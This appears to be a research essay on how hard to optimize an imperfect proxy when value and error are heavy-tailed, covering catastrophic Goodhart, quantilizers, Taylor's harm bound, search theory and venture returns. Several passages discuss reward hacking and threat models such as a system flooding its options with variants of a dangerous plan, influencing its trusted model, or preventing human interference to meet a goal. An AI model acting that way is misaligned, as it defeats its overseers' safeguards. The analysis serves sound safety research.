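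If true value and error are both normally distributed with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, the estimate of the true value is half the score. A score of 20 would then imply that the project's true value and the error are each ten standard deviations above average. If a project actually scored 20, that would be better evidence that one of the two assumed distributions is wrong.

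Statisticians usually want protection from outliers. *Simple proof of robustness for Bayesian heavy-tailed linear regression models* (2025) calls a method not robust if one observation can have an arbitrary impact on the estimate. But a foundation looking for rare discoveries should let one extraordinary score change its decision completely when the errors in its scores are light-tailed.

### Why one part usually dominates

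If V and X have the same distribution and add up to 1,000, the most likely split is 500 each when both are normal. When both are exponential, every split is equally likely. When both are heavy-tailed, one of them usually accounts for nearly all of the 1,000. In Taleb's example of two people who together own $36 million, one person usually owns nearly all of it.

If V and X each have a Pareto tail index of 1.3 and a minimum of 1, V alone exceeds 1,000 about once in 7,900 draws, while V and X both exceed 500 only about once in 10 million. Doubling a threshold divides the probability of exceeding it by about 2.5, whether the threshold goes from 1 to 2 or from 500 to 1,000. Raising the threshold for V from 500 to 1,000 takes one doubling, but raising the threshold for X from 1 to 500 takes about nine.

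*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (Thomas and Kwa, 2023) plots which pairs of V and X are most likely when their sum exceeds a threshold. With normal distributions, V and X are both moderately large in the likely pairs, because a normal variable that is at least four standard deviations above average has less than a 1% chance of being five above. With heavy tails, either V or X is large in the likely pairs and the other is ordinary. The exponential distribution is the boundary between the two patterns.

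Probability theorists call distributions with this property subexponential. If X₁ and X₂ are two independent draws of X, then P(X₁ + X₂ > t) divided by P(X > t) approaches 2 as t grows. The limit is 2 because a large sum usually comes from one large draw, and either draw can be the large one. Most familiar heavy-tailed distributions are subexponential, including the Pareto and the lognormal.

If the error is independent of true value, there are four cases:

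| True value | Error | What lies behind an extreme score | Expected true value as selection gets stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light-tailed | Light-tailed | Usually some of each | Keeps rising if V has no maximum and the error's tail is lighter than exponential |
| Heavy-tailed | Light-tailed | Nearly always true value | Rises almost in step with the score |
| Light-tailed | Heavy-tailed | Nearly always error | Returns to the average |
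| Heavy-tailed | Heavy-tailed | One or the other, rarely both | Depends on how the two tails compare |

Large product experiments, such as those at the search engine Bing, have nearly light-tailed errors because each result is an average over many users.

### Two theorems about strict selection

Kwa and colleagues prove two theorems about the expected value of V when U exceeds a threshold t. Unlike the same paper's theorems on KL penalties, these model optimization as simple selection. A quantilizer also works this way, with t as its cutoff.

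The favourable theorem requires P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) to approach zero as t grows, as it does for normal errors. If V is independent of X and has a finite mean and no maximum, the expected V among outputs scoring above t then grows without limit as t rises. For any level c, an output with V below c needs an error above t − c to pass the threshold, while one with V above c + 1 can pass with an error one unit smaller. As t grows, the smaller error becomes overwhelmingly more likely, so the share of selected outputs with V below c approaches zero, however high c is.

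The unfavourable theorem applies when X is subexponential and the tail of V is lighter by more than a factor of t. Formally, for some power p above 1,

t^p · P(V > t) / P(X > t) → 0

If V is also independent of X and has a finite mean, its expected value among the selected outputs returns to the average over all outputs. The proof shows that nearly every selected output has an ordinary V and a very large X. The error's tail is so flat there that a fairly good output is hardly more likely to pass the threshold than a poor one, so selection barely changes the distribution of V.

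In Thomas and Kwa's plotted example, expected true value rises under light selection and then falls back as selection gets stricter. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, although "catastrophic" only means that selection gains nothing. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* (2023), the technical sequel, shows that selection can't do worse than a random choice if error and value are independent. For any fixed error x, an output passes the threshold t when its true value V is above t − x, so the outputs that pass have an average value at least as high as the overall average.

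True value can fall towards the average well before it gets there, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang explain how a score becomes misleading on the way. Suppose the error follows a power law with tail index a_X above 1. An output of value v passes the threshold t if its error exceeds t − v, and a power law that passes a bar overshoots it by an amount proportional to the bar. The average score of such outputs is therefore

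t + (t − v) / (a_X − 1)

Worse outputs need larger errors to pass the cutoff, so those that pass overshoot it by more and score higher than better outputs. Among the top candidates, a higher score then means a slightly worse output.

A high overall correlation between score and value does little to keep stricter selection from becoming counterproductive. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rule of thumb for when this may happen. At a correlation of 0.9, choosing from anything narrower than the top 49% is already risky, and at 0.99 the limit is the top 14%. Choosing safely from the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. The rule comes from models in which true value has a maximum, so it is far too cautious when value is heavy-tailed.

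### When both tails are heavy

Suppose the true value V and the error X both follow Pareto distributions with a tail index of 1.3, and the error's scale is half that of the value. Halving the scale multiplies the chance of passing any high threshold by 0.5^1.3, or about 0.41. For every 100 outputs that pass because of true value, about 41 pass because of error, so about 71% of extreme scores reflect high true value. If the error's scale is double the value's, about 29% do. These proportions stay the same as the threshold rises.

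A project with a score of 1,000 is then worth either about 1,000 or about as much as an ordinary project. With the smaller error, its expected value is about 710, but hardly any project with that score is worth close to that.

False winners can make up most of the picks without removing most of the value. With a perfect score, a random pick from the top 0.01% is worth about 5,200 on average. With an error of twice the value's scale, 71% of the picks are false, but the average is still about 3,900. False winners raise the cutoff for the top 0.01% and displace real ones, but the real ones they displace are the least valuable. The discoveries that account for most of the value still score above the cutoff.

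If the error has a heavier tail than the value, the share of real winners shrinks as the threshold rises. Write a_V for the value's tail index and a_X for the error's. At a high threshold t, the proportion of real winners to false ones is about t^(a_X − a_V), and a real winner is worth t · a_V/(a_V − 1) on average. The contribution of real winners to expected value therefore changes in proportion to

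t^(1 − (a_V − a_X))

This grows with t as long as the gap between the indices is less than one. Expected value returns to the average only when the error's index is more than one below the value's, which is also what the unfavourable theorem requires for two Pareto tails. The table shows the outcome for a value index of 1.3 when both distributions have a minimum of 1 and the overall average value is 4.3.

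| Error's tail index | Real winners, scores above 1,000 | Mean true value | Real winners, scores above 1,000,000 | Mean true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 50% | 2,200 | 50% | 2.2 million |
| 1.1 | 20% | 870 | 6% | 260,000 |
| 0.8 | 3% | 140 | 0.1% | 4,300 |
| 0.2 | 0.05% | 6 | 1 in 4 million | 5 |

With an error index of 0.8, raising the threshold from 1,000 to a million increases the mean true value about thirtyfold, even though 999 out of 1,000 selected outputs then pass because of a large error. Stricter selection would stop increasing the mean true value only if the error index were below 0.3. At 0.3, about one output in 63 would have an error more than a million times the minimum, which would be hard to overlook.

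By contrast, if true value has a tail index of 3, any error with an index below 2 brings expected value back to the average. The heavier the tail of true value, the heavier the error's tail must be to cancel the benefit of selection, so in this model heavy-tailed value favours strict selection even when the score is inaccurate. But this holds only if outputs that score high because of error do no harm. In the model they do none, because error is independent of value and these outputs are therefore ordinary apart from their scores.

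El-Mhamdi and Hoang also study two power laws, with tail indices above 2 so that correlations exist. They state a theorem that the correlation between score and value among top candidates turns negative as soon as the error has the heavier tail. But their formula contains a constant they describe as positive, which is positive only when the gap between the indices exceeds one. With indices of 3 for the value and 2.5 for the error, for example, the constant is negative, so the correlation is positive. With this correction, the correlation turns negative only when the error's index is more than one below the value's, which is the threshold derived above.

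Even a moderately heavy tail in the value greatly delays the point at which stricter selection becomes harmful. In an example from El-Mhamdi and Hoang with a value index of 6 and an error index of 2.5, stricter selection became harmful only at about one in four million. With a bounded goal and equally small errors, it would have become harmful at roughly one in 256.

### Other heavy tails

With other heavy-tailed distributions, a difference in scale can matter far more. In an example from Thomas and Kwa, V has the same kind of tail as X but half the scale, and strict selection yields no gain in V. This happens with stretched-exponential distributions, whose tails are heavier than exponential but lighter than any power law. Suppose P(X > t) is exp(−√t) and V is distributed like X/2. Then about 2% of scores above 100 are high because of V rather than error, as are about 0.03% of those above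 400 and about one in 10^18 of those above 10,000. With Pareto tails of index 1.3 and the same difference in scale, the share is 29% at every threshold.

The lognormal lies between these cases. If V and X are lognormal with the same spread (the standard deviation of the logarithm) and V has half the scale of X, the share of real winners falls roughly as a power of the threshold, and that power depends on the spread. As the threshold rises, expected value keeps growing if the spread is above about 0.83 and returns to the average if it is below. A foundation whose project values look lognormal therefore needs to know their spread before it can tell how far to trust an extreme score.

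Gui and colleagues recommend identifying the error's tail by plotting, for outputs known to have low true value, the logarithm of the share that score above each level. A line that keeps steepening indicates a tail like the normal distribution's. A straight line indicates an exponential tail, and one that flattens indicates a heavy tail. The method needs reliable labels and cannot detect errors too rare to appear in the sample. In one of their simulations, errors followed a Student's t distribution with a tail index of 30, and true value was still rising when the highest-scoring of 512 outputs was selected. In theory, true value must eventually fall back to the average, but at a batch size far beyond 512. Gui and colleagues therefore advise against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the number of outputs tested.

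A second, independent score can separate discoveries from errors much more easily than better knowledge of the tails can. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest combining several measures, but warn that a plain average is as heavy-tailed as its worst component. With two scores whose errors both have a tail index of 1.3 and the same scale as the value, averaging cuts the share of false winners only from 50% to 45%. Taking the lower of the two scores works far better, because a false winner then needs two large errors at once. The probability that both errors exceed t is t^(-2.6), so among scores above 1,000 only about one winner in 8,000 is false. The method fails if the same flaw inflates both scores, as might happen if the scorers were trained on similar data.

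### When errors depend on value

Independence is the weakest assumption in these results. A review published with Thomas and Kwa's post calls it implausible because a proxy usually fails in particular kinds of situation. Smiling faces are normally a sign of happy people, but not in a world with more artificial faces than human ones. An expert normally judges research proposals well, but perhaps not one that contains superhumanly clever manipulation. In such cases, the false winner is an unusual output whose features make the proxy fail, rather than an ordinary output with a lucky score.

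Thomas and Kwa acknowledge that the true value V and the error X may be dependent. They expect more complicated plans to have larger effects on the world and to be harder to evaluate, so V and X would be large together. Dependence can also help, since some very good work, such as a formal proof, is easy to check.

When errors depend on true value, a high score may not mean high value even if the errors are light-tailed and unbiased. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true value, V, is normal with a standard deviation of one. The score is exact for outputs more than one standard deviation from the average, and has a normal error with a standard deviation of two for the rest. The error averages zero at every level of V, yet the highest scores come almost entirely from outputs within one standard deviation of the average. As the score threshold rises, expected true value levels off,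 whereas with independent normal errors it would grow without limit. Kwa and colleagues give its limit as zero, the overall average, but the limit is actually one, because the better outputs in that range need smaller errors to pass the threshold.

Selecting the highest-scoring outputs can also do worse than choosing at random. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* constructs a case in which outputs are equally likely to be overrated or underrated, by amounts that grow rapidly as outputs get worse. Bad outputs that were overrated then fill the top of the ranking. Gui and colleagues prove a similar result for normally distributed errors whose spread depends on a bounded true value. As selection gets stricter, the expected true value of the selected outputs approaches the value at which errors have the widest spread, even if that is the lowest value. In their simulations, this happened with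 scorers that were quite accurate overall, including one with a ranking accuracy of 83%.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the harm can be unlimited. In their example, true values run from zero downwards, and worse ones are exponentially rarer. The error has an average of zero and the same small variance at every level of value. Only its tail index changes, from 4 for the best outputs towards 3 for the very worst. This makes expected true value fall without limit as selection gets stricter, and a designer who checked only the score's bias and variance would miss the problem. But the fall is slow. At a score a million times the error's typical size, the most likely true value is about −3, compared with an overall average of −1.

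None of these examples has the heavy upper tail of true value that would make a foundation want to search hard. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, by Majka and El-Mhamdi, drops the independence assumption and tabulates the outcomes for different tails, but does not solve the case of dependent errors and heavy-tailed value. Simple examples show that a high score in that case can mean either high value or a large error.

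Suppose a scorer misjudges every project by a factor of ten, too high or too low with equal probability, and true value follows a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1.3. The error then grows with the value, so the two are dependent. Nearly every top-scoring project is overrated tenfold, and a foundation that took the scores literally would be badly disappointed. But true value still rises on average in proportion to the score, and a random pick from a small top fraction is worth on average about 73% of what it would be if the scores were perfect.

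Suppose instead that the scorer can only give marks from 0 to 10, while true value has heavy tails in both directions. A discovery worth 5,000 that gets a 10 has an error of −4,990, and a disaster worth −5,000 that gets a 10 has an error of +5,010. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out, in a discussion they call speculative, that the upper tail of the error is then essentially the lower tail of true value. Whether pushing for high marks helps or harms may depend mostly on whether disasters or discoveries have the heavier tail.

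## How hard to optimize when hidden harm is possible

In the simplest model, a false winner is an ordinary project with a lucky score, so a foundation that funds one wastes money but does no damage. Some real proposals would do damage, such as a drug programme with dangerous side effects, which might get a top score from a model based only on expected benefits. Hidden harm is the damage that the proxy does not measure, and c is its average over the base distribution. Suppose the least valuable project is worth 1. If one in 1,000 of the proposals from the foundation's model would do hidden harm of 1,000 and the rest would do none, then c = 1.

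### A limit on hidden harm

Taylor proved that a quantilizer's expected hidden harm is at most c/q. The limit follows from the 1/q cap on how much more likely a quantilizer can make any output. An output contributes its probability times its damage to the expected harm. Damage is never negative, so no contribution grows by more than a factor of 1/q, and neither does their sum:

expected hidden harm ≤ c / q

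In the example, a batch of 10,000 proposals contains about ten harmful ones. At worst, all ten are among the hundred top scorers, and a 1% quantilizer has a 10% chance of choosing a harmful one and doing damage of 1,000. The expected harm is then 100, which equals the limit c/q. This limit holds even if the foundation doesn't know which proposals are harmful.

No other rule with the same limit on expected harm has a higher expected score than the 1% quantilizer. Let r be the largest factor by which a rule raises the probability of any output. If all the hidden harm lies in that output, the rule's expected harm is r × c. To keep the worst case at or below 100c, a designer must therefore choose a rule that raises no probability more than a hundredfold. The 1% quantilizer has the highest expected score among these rules because it gives the full hundredfold increase to the top-scoring outputs.

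Best-of-100 also raises no output's probability more than a hundredfold, so it has the same limit on harm as the quantilizer. With accurate scores and a tail index of 1.3, its outputs have an average value of about 136, compared with 150 for the quantilizer. A KL penalty doesn't cap how many times more likely an output can become, so knowing c is not enough to limit its harm. A rule that picks outputs from outside the base distribution has no limit on harm, because those outputs add nothing to c, however harmful they are.

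A commenter on *explained simply quantilizers*, an introductory post, says this theorem is useful when a designer can easily specify a safe way of behaving but knows nothing about the possible harm except that it is never negative.

### When to maximize, imitate or quantilize

A proxy can also miss benefits, and Carey works out which strategy has the best guarantee in that case. True value is the score plus a hidden gain or loss, and the designer knows only that this hidden part averages at least −c over the base distribution. Carey reasons that a teacher may leave something out of the instructions but should then demonstrate it properly.

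| Hidden gains | Hidden losses | Strategy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| None, or limited | Unlimited | Quantilize |
| Unlimited | Limited | Maximize or imitate, whichever has the better guarantee |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Imitate |

If hidden losses are limited to L per output, a maximizer is guaranteed at least the highest score minus L, while an imitator is guaranteed at least the average score minus c. A quantilizer has a weaker guarantee than the maximizer because it could also lose L on every output in its pool, and its scores are lower. With a tail index of 1.3, maximizing over 10,000 outputs guarantees an expected value of about 3,700 even if L is 1,000, whereas imitation guarantees at most 4.3.

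If gains and losses are both unlimited, every strategy except imitating the base distribution can do arbitrarily badly. Any other strategy makes some output more likely than it was in the base distribution and another less likely. An enormous loss on the first output and an enormous gain on the second can cancel out in the base distribution, so the designer sees nothing wrong. They no longer cancel once the strategy changes the probabilities.

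Even limited hidden gains weaken the quantilizer's guarantee. If no output is worth more than its score plus B, Carey's limit on the expected hidden loss becomes (c + (1 − q)B)/q. With c = 1 and q = 1%, increasing B from 0 to 10 raises the limit from 100 to 1,090.

A foundation whose scoring model misses great discoveries therefore can't rely on the net average of gains and losses. If it can measure the average harm separately, Taylor's limit on harm still holds. But the quantilizer may then exclude valuable projects that the foundation would sometimes have funded under plain imitation.

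Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated control tasks, using recordings of human play as the base distribution. In one, a one-legged robot had to keep hopping and travel far, but the proxy measured how far it leaned forward. In all three tasks, the quantilizers did better than systems trained to maximize the proxy, which exploited it and performed badly. The 1% quantilizer also clearly beat imitation at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation at driving a car up a hill and at video pinball. Pinball was the only task in which hidden gains were impossible and the guarantee applied. Carey had only 380 recordings of it, so the top 1% was about four games, which may have been too few to learn from.

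### The best q when value is heavy-tailed

Suppose the score is accurate apart from hidden harm, and value follows a Pareto distribution with tail index a and a minimum of 1. Subtracting the worst-case harm from the expected value of a quantilizer's pick gives

guaranteed value = (a / (a − 1)) · q^(-1/a) − c / q

At a tail index of 1.3, cutting q tenfold multiplies the expected value by 5.9 and the worst-case harm by ten, so harm eventually overtakes value. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best q:

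1/q = [(a − 1) · c]^(-a/(a − 1))

If (a − 1) · c is 1 or more, the best choice is q = 1, which means imitating the base distribution.

| Tail index of value | Best q when c = 1 | Best q when c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1 in 100 billion | 1 in 10^22 |
| 1.3 | 0.5% | 1 in 4 million |
| 1.5 | 12.5% | 1 in 8,000 |
| 2 | imitate | 1% |
| 3 | imitate | 9% |

With a = 1.3 and c = 1, the best quantilizer's picks are worth 240 on average. Subtracting the worst-case harm of 184 leaves a guaranteed value of about 55, compared with 3.3 for imitation. With a = 3 and c = 0.1, the best quantilizer guarantees 2.2 and imitation guarantees 1.4, so the choice between them makes little difference.

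Heavier tails justify harder optimization even after allowing for their higher average value. If c is 10% of the average value, the best q is about 0.014% at a tail index of 1.3 and 16% at a tail index of 3. For an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the best q equals c, so if the hidden harm is 0.1, it is best to choose from the top 10%.

Following the formula when the tail is heavy means accepting a lot of possible harm. At the best q, the worst-case harm is always 1/a of the expected value, or 77% when a = 1.3. A foundation that dislikes harm more than it likes an equal benefit should give harm extra weight, which has the same effect as raising c.

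When the tail index is 1 or below, there is no best q, because the expected value is infinite for every q and stays infinite after subtracting a finite harm. In a real batch, the best value is finite. But when the index is below 1, that value typically grows faster than the number of outputs, while the worst-case harm grows only in proportion to that number, so larger searches keep improving the balance between value and harm.

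### Hidden harm as the price of a draw

The same formula appeared in labour economics 45 years before Taylor's proposal, in McCall's *Economics of Information and Job Search* (1970). In McCall's model, an unemployed worker pays c for each job offer and accepts the first one above a threshold. If a fraction q of offers pass, the worker needs 1/q offers on average, at an average total cost of c/q. The expected return is the average acceptable offer minus c/q, which is the quantilizer's guaranteed value with the price of an offer in place of hidden harm.

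The comparison also helps explain Taylor's limit. A quantilizer that works by sampling draws about 1/q outputs for each one it accepts. The rejected outputs do no harm, but in the worst case the expected harm from the accepted one equals the total expected harm from using all 1/q draws.

McCall's best threshold is the one at which another draw gains, on average, exactly what it costs:

average of (offer − threshold), counting lower offers as zero = c

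This rule works for any distribution with a finite mean. For a Pareto with a = 1.3 and c = 1, the threshold is about 55, which is also the cutoff of the best quantile. The threshold always equals the expected return from the whole search, so the guaranteed value above was also 55. A worker whose income without a job exceeds that return should stop looking, and McCall uses this to explain why some people drop out of the labour market. Likewise, the foundation shouldn't use the quantilizer if its own staff can reliably find a project worth more than 55.

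A satisficer with the best threshold matches the best quantilizer only if the designer has estimated the tail correctly. Suppose the designer assumes a tail index of 1.3 but the true index is 1.5. Only one output in 411 then exceeds the threshold of 55, so the satisficer's worst-case harm is 411, while the quantilizer's remains 184. Similarly, McCall's job seekers who overestimate the wages on offer set their thresholds too high and stay unemployed longer than they expected.

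Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979) extended the theory to searches with several different sources. Each source is a closed box with its own price to open and its own distribution of rewards. Weitzman assigns each box a reservation price, the amount already in hand at which opening the box would break even on average. Without delays, McCall's equation gives this number. The best strategy is to open boxes in order of reservation price, highest first, and to stop once the best reward found exceeds the reservation price of every unopened box.

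Searching in order of reservation price can mean starting with a long shot. In Weitzman's example, a company can develop two technologies but will use only one. Alpha costs 15 and saves either 55 or 100, with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes twice as long, and saves 240 with a probability of 20% and nothing otherwise. After discounting for delay, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone 19.7. Yet trying omega first has an expected value of 56.3, compared with 55.9 for trying alpha first, because the company can still develop alpha if omega fails. Only the upper part of a payoff distribution affects the reservation price, since the searcher can discard a poor result.

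The same reasoning applies to choosing between base distributions. A cautious proposal-writing model with a tail index of 3 and a hidden harm of 0.1 has a reservation price of 2.2. An adventurous one with a tail index of 1.3 has a reservation price of 55, even though its hidden harm is ten times as high.

Researchers already apply this theory to computing costs. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-$N$ for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) treats each answer from a language model as a box with a price, and *Pandora's AI Model Routing Box* (2026) uses reservation prices to decide which AI model should handle a request. But the price of computing is known in advance, and Weitzman's searcher learns what a box is worth by opening it. A foundation that reads a proposal's score still doesn't know the proposal's true value or its hidden harm. This is closer to a variant in the 2026 paper, in which the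 searcher may take a box without opening it, at the risk that it is worth less than expected.

### How far to trust the formula

The limit c/q describes the case where harm is concentrated as much as possible at the top of the ranking. If harm is unrelated to the score, expected harm stays at c for every q, and the foundation should maximize. Between these extremes, the result depends on how quickly harm rises as q falls. If each tenfold cut in q multiplies expected harm by five, stricter selection is eventually worthwhile at a tail index of 1.3, where the same cut multiplies value by 5.9. At a tail index of 3, the cut multiplies value by only 2.2, so harm eventually outweighs value.

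Knowing how heavy the tail of the harm is also tightens the limit on expected harm. In the worst case, the pool consists of the most harmful outputs in the base distribution. If harm follows a Pareto distribution with mean c and tail index b, the average harm in that pool is c · q^(-1/b), which is less than c/q. With tail indices of 1.3 for value and 1.1 for harm, and c = 1, the best q is then about 1 in 11,000 instead of 1 in 200. If harm has a lighter tail than value, value eventually outgrows harm as q shrinks, so no restraint is necessary. If harm has a tail index of 1 or below, its average is infinite and Taylor's guarantee places no limit on it.

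Some assumption about harm is unavoidable. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues prove in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) that if scores can be wrong in any way, no strategy can have a worst-case loss below half that of the worst strategy. This is because every set of true values has a mirror-image set that would produce the same scores, and a choice that is good under one is bad under the other. A trusted base distribution rules out many of these possibilities.

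Everitt and colleagues find that choosing randomly among high-scoring options can help when good options far outnumber corrupted ones. In their simplest case, at least half of the options whose scores might be corrupt must have at least half of the maximum value. The foundation's batch is far from meeting this condition, with only five great discoveries in 10,000. If it also contains five exploits with equally high scores, a random choice among those ten will be an exploit half the time.

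Measuring c is difficult because the harm may come from very rare outputs. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) notes that an automated judge can agree with the true reward on typical outputs and still overrate a few rare ones, so a typical sample doesn't reveal the problem. Suppose one proposal in 100,000 does damage of 100,000, which makes c = 1. A foundation that checks 10,000 proposals has a 90% chance of finding no harm. Gui and colleagues prove a related result for best-of-N. If true value ranges from 0 to 1 and one score in a million is corrupt, selecting from batches of up to 10,000 can give results within 0.01 of those from a clean score, even if much larger batches would lose the whole benefit of selection.

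It is better to look for harm among the outputs that optimization makes more likely. *How to post-train on a surrogate* proposes collecting expert labels on these outputs. In its experiments, which include writing clinical notes, correcting the judge with these labels reduced reward hacking, while correcting it with samples from the model in training did not. The foundation could likewise have experts examine a sample of its top 1% to estimate the quantilizer's actual expected harm instead of the worst case. A small sample could still miss very rare disasters.

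Small mistakes about c matter a great deal when value is heavy-tailed. At a tail index of 1.3, a tenfold change in c changes the best q by a factor of about 21,500. If the foundation believes c is 0.1 when it is really 1, it will choose from the top one in four million and could lose about 3.5 million on average. If it makes the opposite mistake, it guarantees about 220 when it could have guaranteed 119,000. Mistakes about the tail index also matter, since with c = 1, the best q for an index of 1.3 guarantees 55 if the index is right but −87 if it is really 1.5.

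An alternative to the formula is to find the right strength of selection by trial and error. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* defines a hacking threshold, the strength of selection beyond which true reward no longer rises, and proposes tuning selection to stop there. Its theorem covers true rewards that have a maximum. When value is heavy-tailed, the measured average at each strength depends on a few rare outputs, so finding the threshold takes far more data.

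The guarantee also applies to one choice at a time. If a system makes ten choices in a row, each from the top 10%, it can make a particular sequence ten billion times as likely as it would be without that selection. When harms add up, the limit on total harm is only ten times the limit for one choice, but a plan can be harmful because of how its steps combine. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *soft optimization makes the value target bigger* proposes quantilizing over whole plans and then sampling each step in light of the earlier ones. One commenter there doubts this solves the problem, because plans rarely split exactly into steps that a system can sample this way.

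### Where the base distribution comes from

*MONA* (2025), which proposes a different remedy for reward hacking, argues that q and the base distribution are both hard to set correctly. In a reply to a reader, an author at the research organization Forethought says that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. Commenters on *explained simply quantilizers* are more optimistic and suggest using samples from a language model or another imitator of people. One of them thinks this would already be easy but expects the results to be too poor for practical use.

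These views are compatible, since sampling from an existing model avoids training a quantilizer but takes about 1/q samples for each output. A q of 0.5% requires only about 200 proposals, but a q of one in four million requires four million, and the scoring model has to rank them all. A foundation without the budget for that many proposals has to optimize less than the formula recommends, even if it expects little harm.

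Another commenter worries that a clever system could flood the list of options with thousands of trivial variations on one dangerous plan. The reply is that the trusted model determines how common each kind of plan is, and the system only chooses among that model's outputs. This protection fails if the system can influence the trusted model.

A more basic objection, raised earlier, is that a distribution of ordinary human behaviour contains few great discoveries. A system could reach unusual results through a long series of individually ordinary steps, but it would lose most of the guarantee, as the example of ten choices shows. Broadening the base distribution makes discoveries more common but usually also raises c.

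Broadening the base distribution to include every possible strategy would remove most of the protection. If short computer programs can describe strategies, a program n bits long has a probability of roughly 2^(-n) under that distribution. A quantilizer with a q of one in four million then performs about as well as a maximizer restricted to programs of 22 bits, give or take a constant. Some critics conclude that quantilizing is no safer than limiting the length of a maximizer's output. Their argument does not apply to a distribution of human behaviour, in which a dangerous strategy can be very rare even if its description is short. MIRI similarly argues that a satisficer might build a maximizer to reach its threshold, but a quantilizer is unlikely to do so if building one has a very low probability under the base distribution.

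### Other ways to hold back

If a quantilizer is too lax, its pool fills with mediocre outputs, and if it is too strict, the pool fills with exploits. One alternative is to choose at random among outputs whose scores are within, say, 10% of the highest. This avoids mediocre picks but offers little protection when value is heavy-tailed. With an accurate score and a tail index of 1.3, about 87% of the time no other output in a large batch scores within 10% of the best, so the method picks the top-scoring output, just as a maximizer would.

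Other proposals discard the highest scores. A commenter on *explained simply quantilizers* suggests sampling between the 85th and 95th percentiles, because exploits are most likely at the top. Another replies that the lower band would usually contain bad actions too. If we don't know where the harm lies, cutting off the top slightly weakens the guarantee. Removing the top 1% from a pool of the top 10% leaves 9% of the base distribution, so the limit on harm rises from 10c to about 11c. The expected value falls by 54% if true value has a tail index of 1.3, compared with 8% if it is exponentially distributed.

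Discarding the highest-scoring outputs can still be right if the designer knows that their scores are unreliable. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* derives the best policy from such knowledge. It argues that designers can't choose q from c, because they know neither the harm nor how much of it is acceptable, but that they can test how well a system predicts the value of ordinary outputs. The reasoning behind Taylor's limit shows that a quantilizer multiplies the average prediction error by at most 1/q. If the designer knows a limit on the average distance between predicted and true value, the best policy is always a quantilizer. If the designer instead knows a limit on how improbable the true values are under the predictions, the best policy sometimes avoids the highest scores, where the predictions are too uncertain.

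This approach replaces a guess about harm with something measurable, but it is less convincing for heavy-tailed value. The derivation assumes that all values lie between 0 and 1. If 1 is the value of the greatest possible discovery, nearly all other projects lie close to 0, and a small average error can exceed the value of a good project. Provable limits on error can also be loose. The post cites a limit of about 16% for an image classifier with an estimated error of 1.8%. If a designer overestimated c by the same factor at a tail index of 1.3, the formula above would give a q about 13,000 times too large.

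One commenter objects that almost any way of restraining a system, including a KL penalty, is optimal under some assumption about errors, so the question is which assumption fits. The author agrees but thinks a limit on prediction error is the right assumption and that designers can measure it. Another commenter warns that developers will always be tempted to optimize slightly more. This temptation is especially strong when value is heavy-tailed, and the author hopes deriving q from theory will reduce it.

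Aspiration-based designs replace maximization with a target range. The user specifies the range for the expected result, and the system may choose any plan whose expected result falls within it. Critics object that even a modest goal can lead to conflict with people, because the surest way to reach it may be to prevent interference. This objection is strongest against a system that maximizes its chance of success. An aspiration-based system doesn't have to do that, and its designers can make it favour plans with few side effects among those that meet the target.

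Heavy-tailed value makes the target hard to choose. An expected value of 150 could come from a guaranteed 150 or a one-in-a-million chance of 150 million, so the target needs limits on risk as well as on the average. The user must also decide in advance how much value to ask for, and a foundation looking for discoveries seldom knows how valuable the best one could be.

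## Venture returns and the choice between picking and buying broadly

A foundation that can afford many projects can fund them with little selection, rather than trying to find the best one, and count on a few great successes to make up for the rest. Venture capitalists, who buy stakes in young companies, have long argued over whether this works better than careful picking, and their returns are heavy-tailed enough to make the comparison useful.

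The investment firm Correlation Ventures tallied the outcomes of more than 21,000 venture financings from 2004 to 2013. Levine (2014), in *Venture Outcomes are Even More Skewed Than You Think*, reports that 65% returned less than the money invested, 10% returned at least five times the money and 4% at least ten times. The study counted financing rounds rather than companies, so a company that raised money several times can appear more than once. The firm later repeated the tally, and Levine (2019), in *The Markets Are Great . . . but Venture Outcomes Haven’t Changed Much*, found almost the same results despite a strong market.

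Horsley Bridge, which invests in venture funds, has records of just over 7,000 investments from 1985 to 2014. Evans's *In praise of failure* reports that about half lost money. Roughly 6% of the investments, which received 4.5% of the money, produced about 60% of the returns. Dixon's *Performance Data and the ‘Babe Ruth’ Effect in Venture Capital* (2015) reports that great funds lost money on their investments more often than good funds did, but had much larger successes. Among investments that returned more than ten times the stake, the average return was almost 70 times the stake for great funds and around 20 times for good ones.

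Norwegian tax records include failures, so they avoid some of the gaps in commercial data. Karlsen, Kisseleva and colleagues (2024) used them in *Are Some Angels Better than Others?* to study angel investors, private individuals who invest in other people's start-ups. In the version revised in January 2026, more than a third of completed investments lost everything, and only about a quarter made a profit. The top 10% returned more than three times the stake, and the top 1% about fifty times. The average investment still returned about twice the stake.

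### How heavy the tail is

Othman (2020), in *What AngelList Data Says About Power-Law Returns In Venture Capital*, analysed 1,808 early-stage investments on AngelList, a platform through which investors jointly back start-ups. The returns on the profitable investments were best fitted by a power law with a density exponent of about 2.3. This corresponds to a tail index of about 1.3, the value used in the calculations above.

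Other estimates are mostly lower. In *Venture Capital Portfolio Construction and the Main Factors Impacting the Optimal Strategy*, Farina, Arpaia and colleagues (2023) chose an index of 1.05 to match several industry studies. Reaction Wheel's blog post *Power Laws in Venture* collects more than a dozen estimates, some of them rough calculations from published charts. SyndicateRoom's *The science of startup investing* uses records of individual British deals.

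| Data | Tail index |
|---|---|
| Othman, profitable AngelList investments | 1.3 |
| Farina and colleagues, fit to industry studies | 1.05 |
| Reaction Wheel, venture and angel returns | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| SyndicateRoom, British deals | 0.8 |
| Karlsen and colleagues, from the top 10% to the top 1% | about 0.8 |

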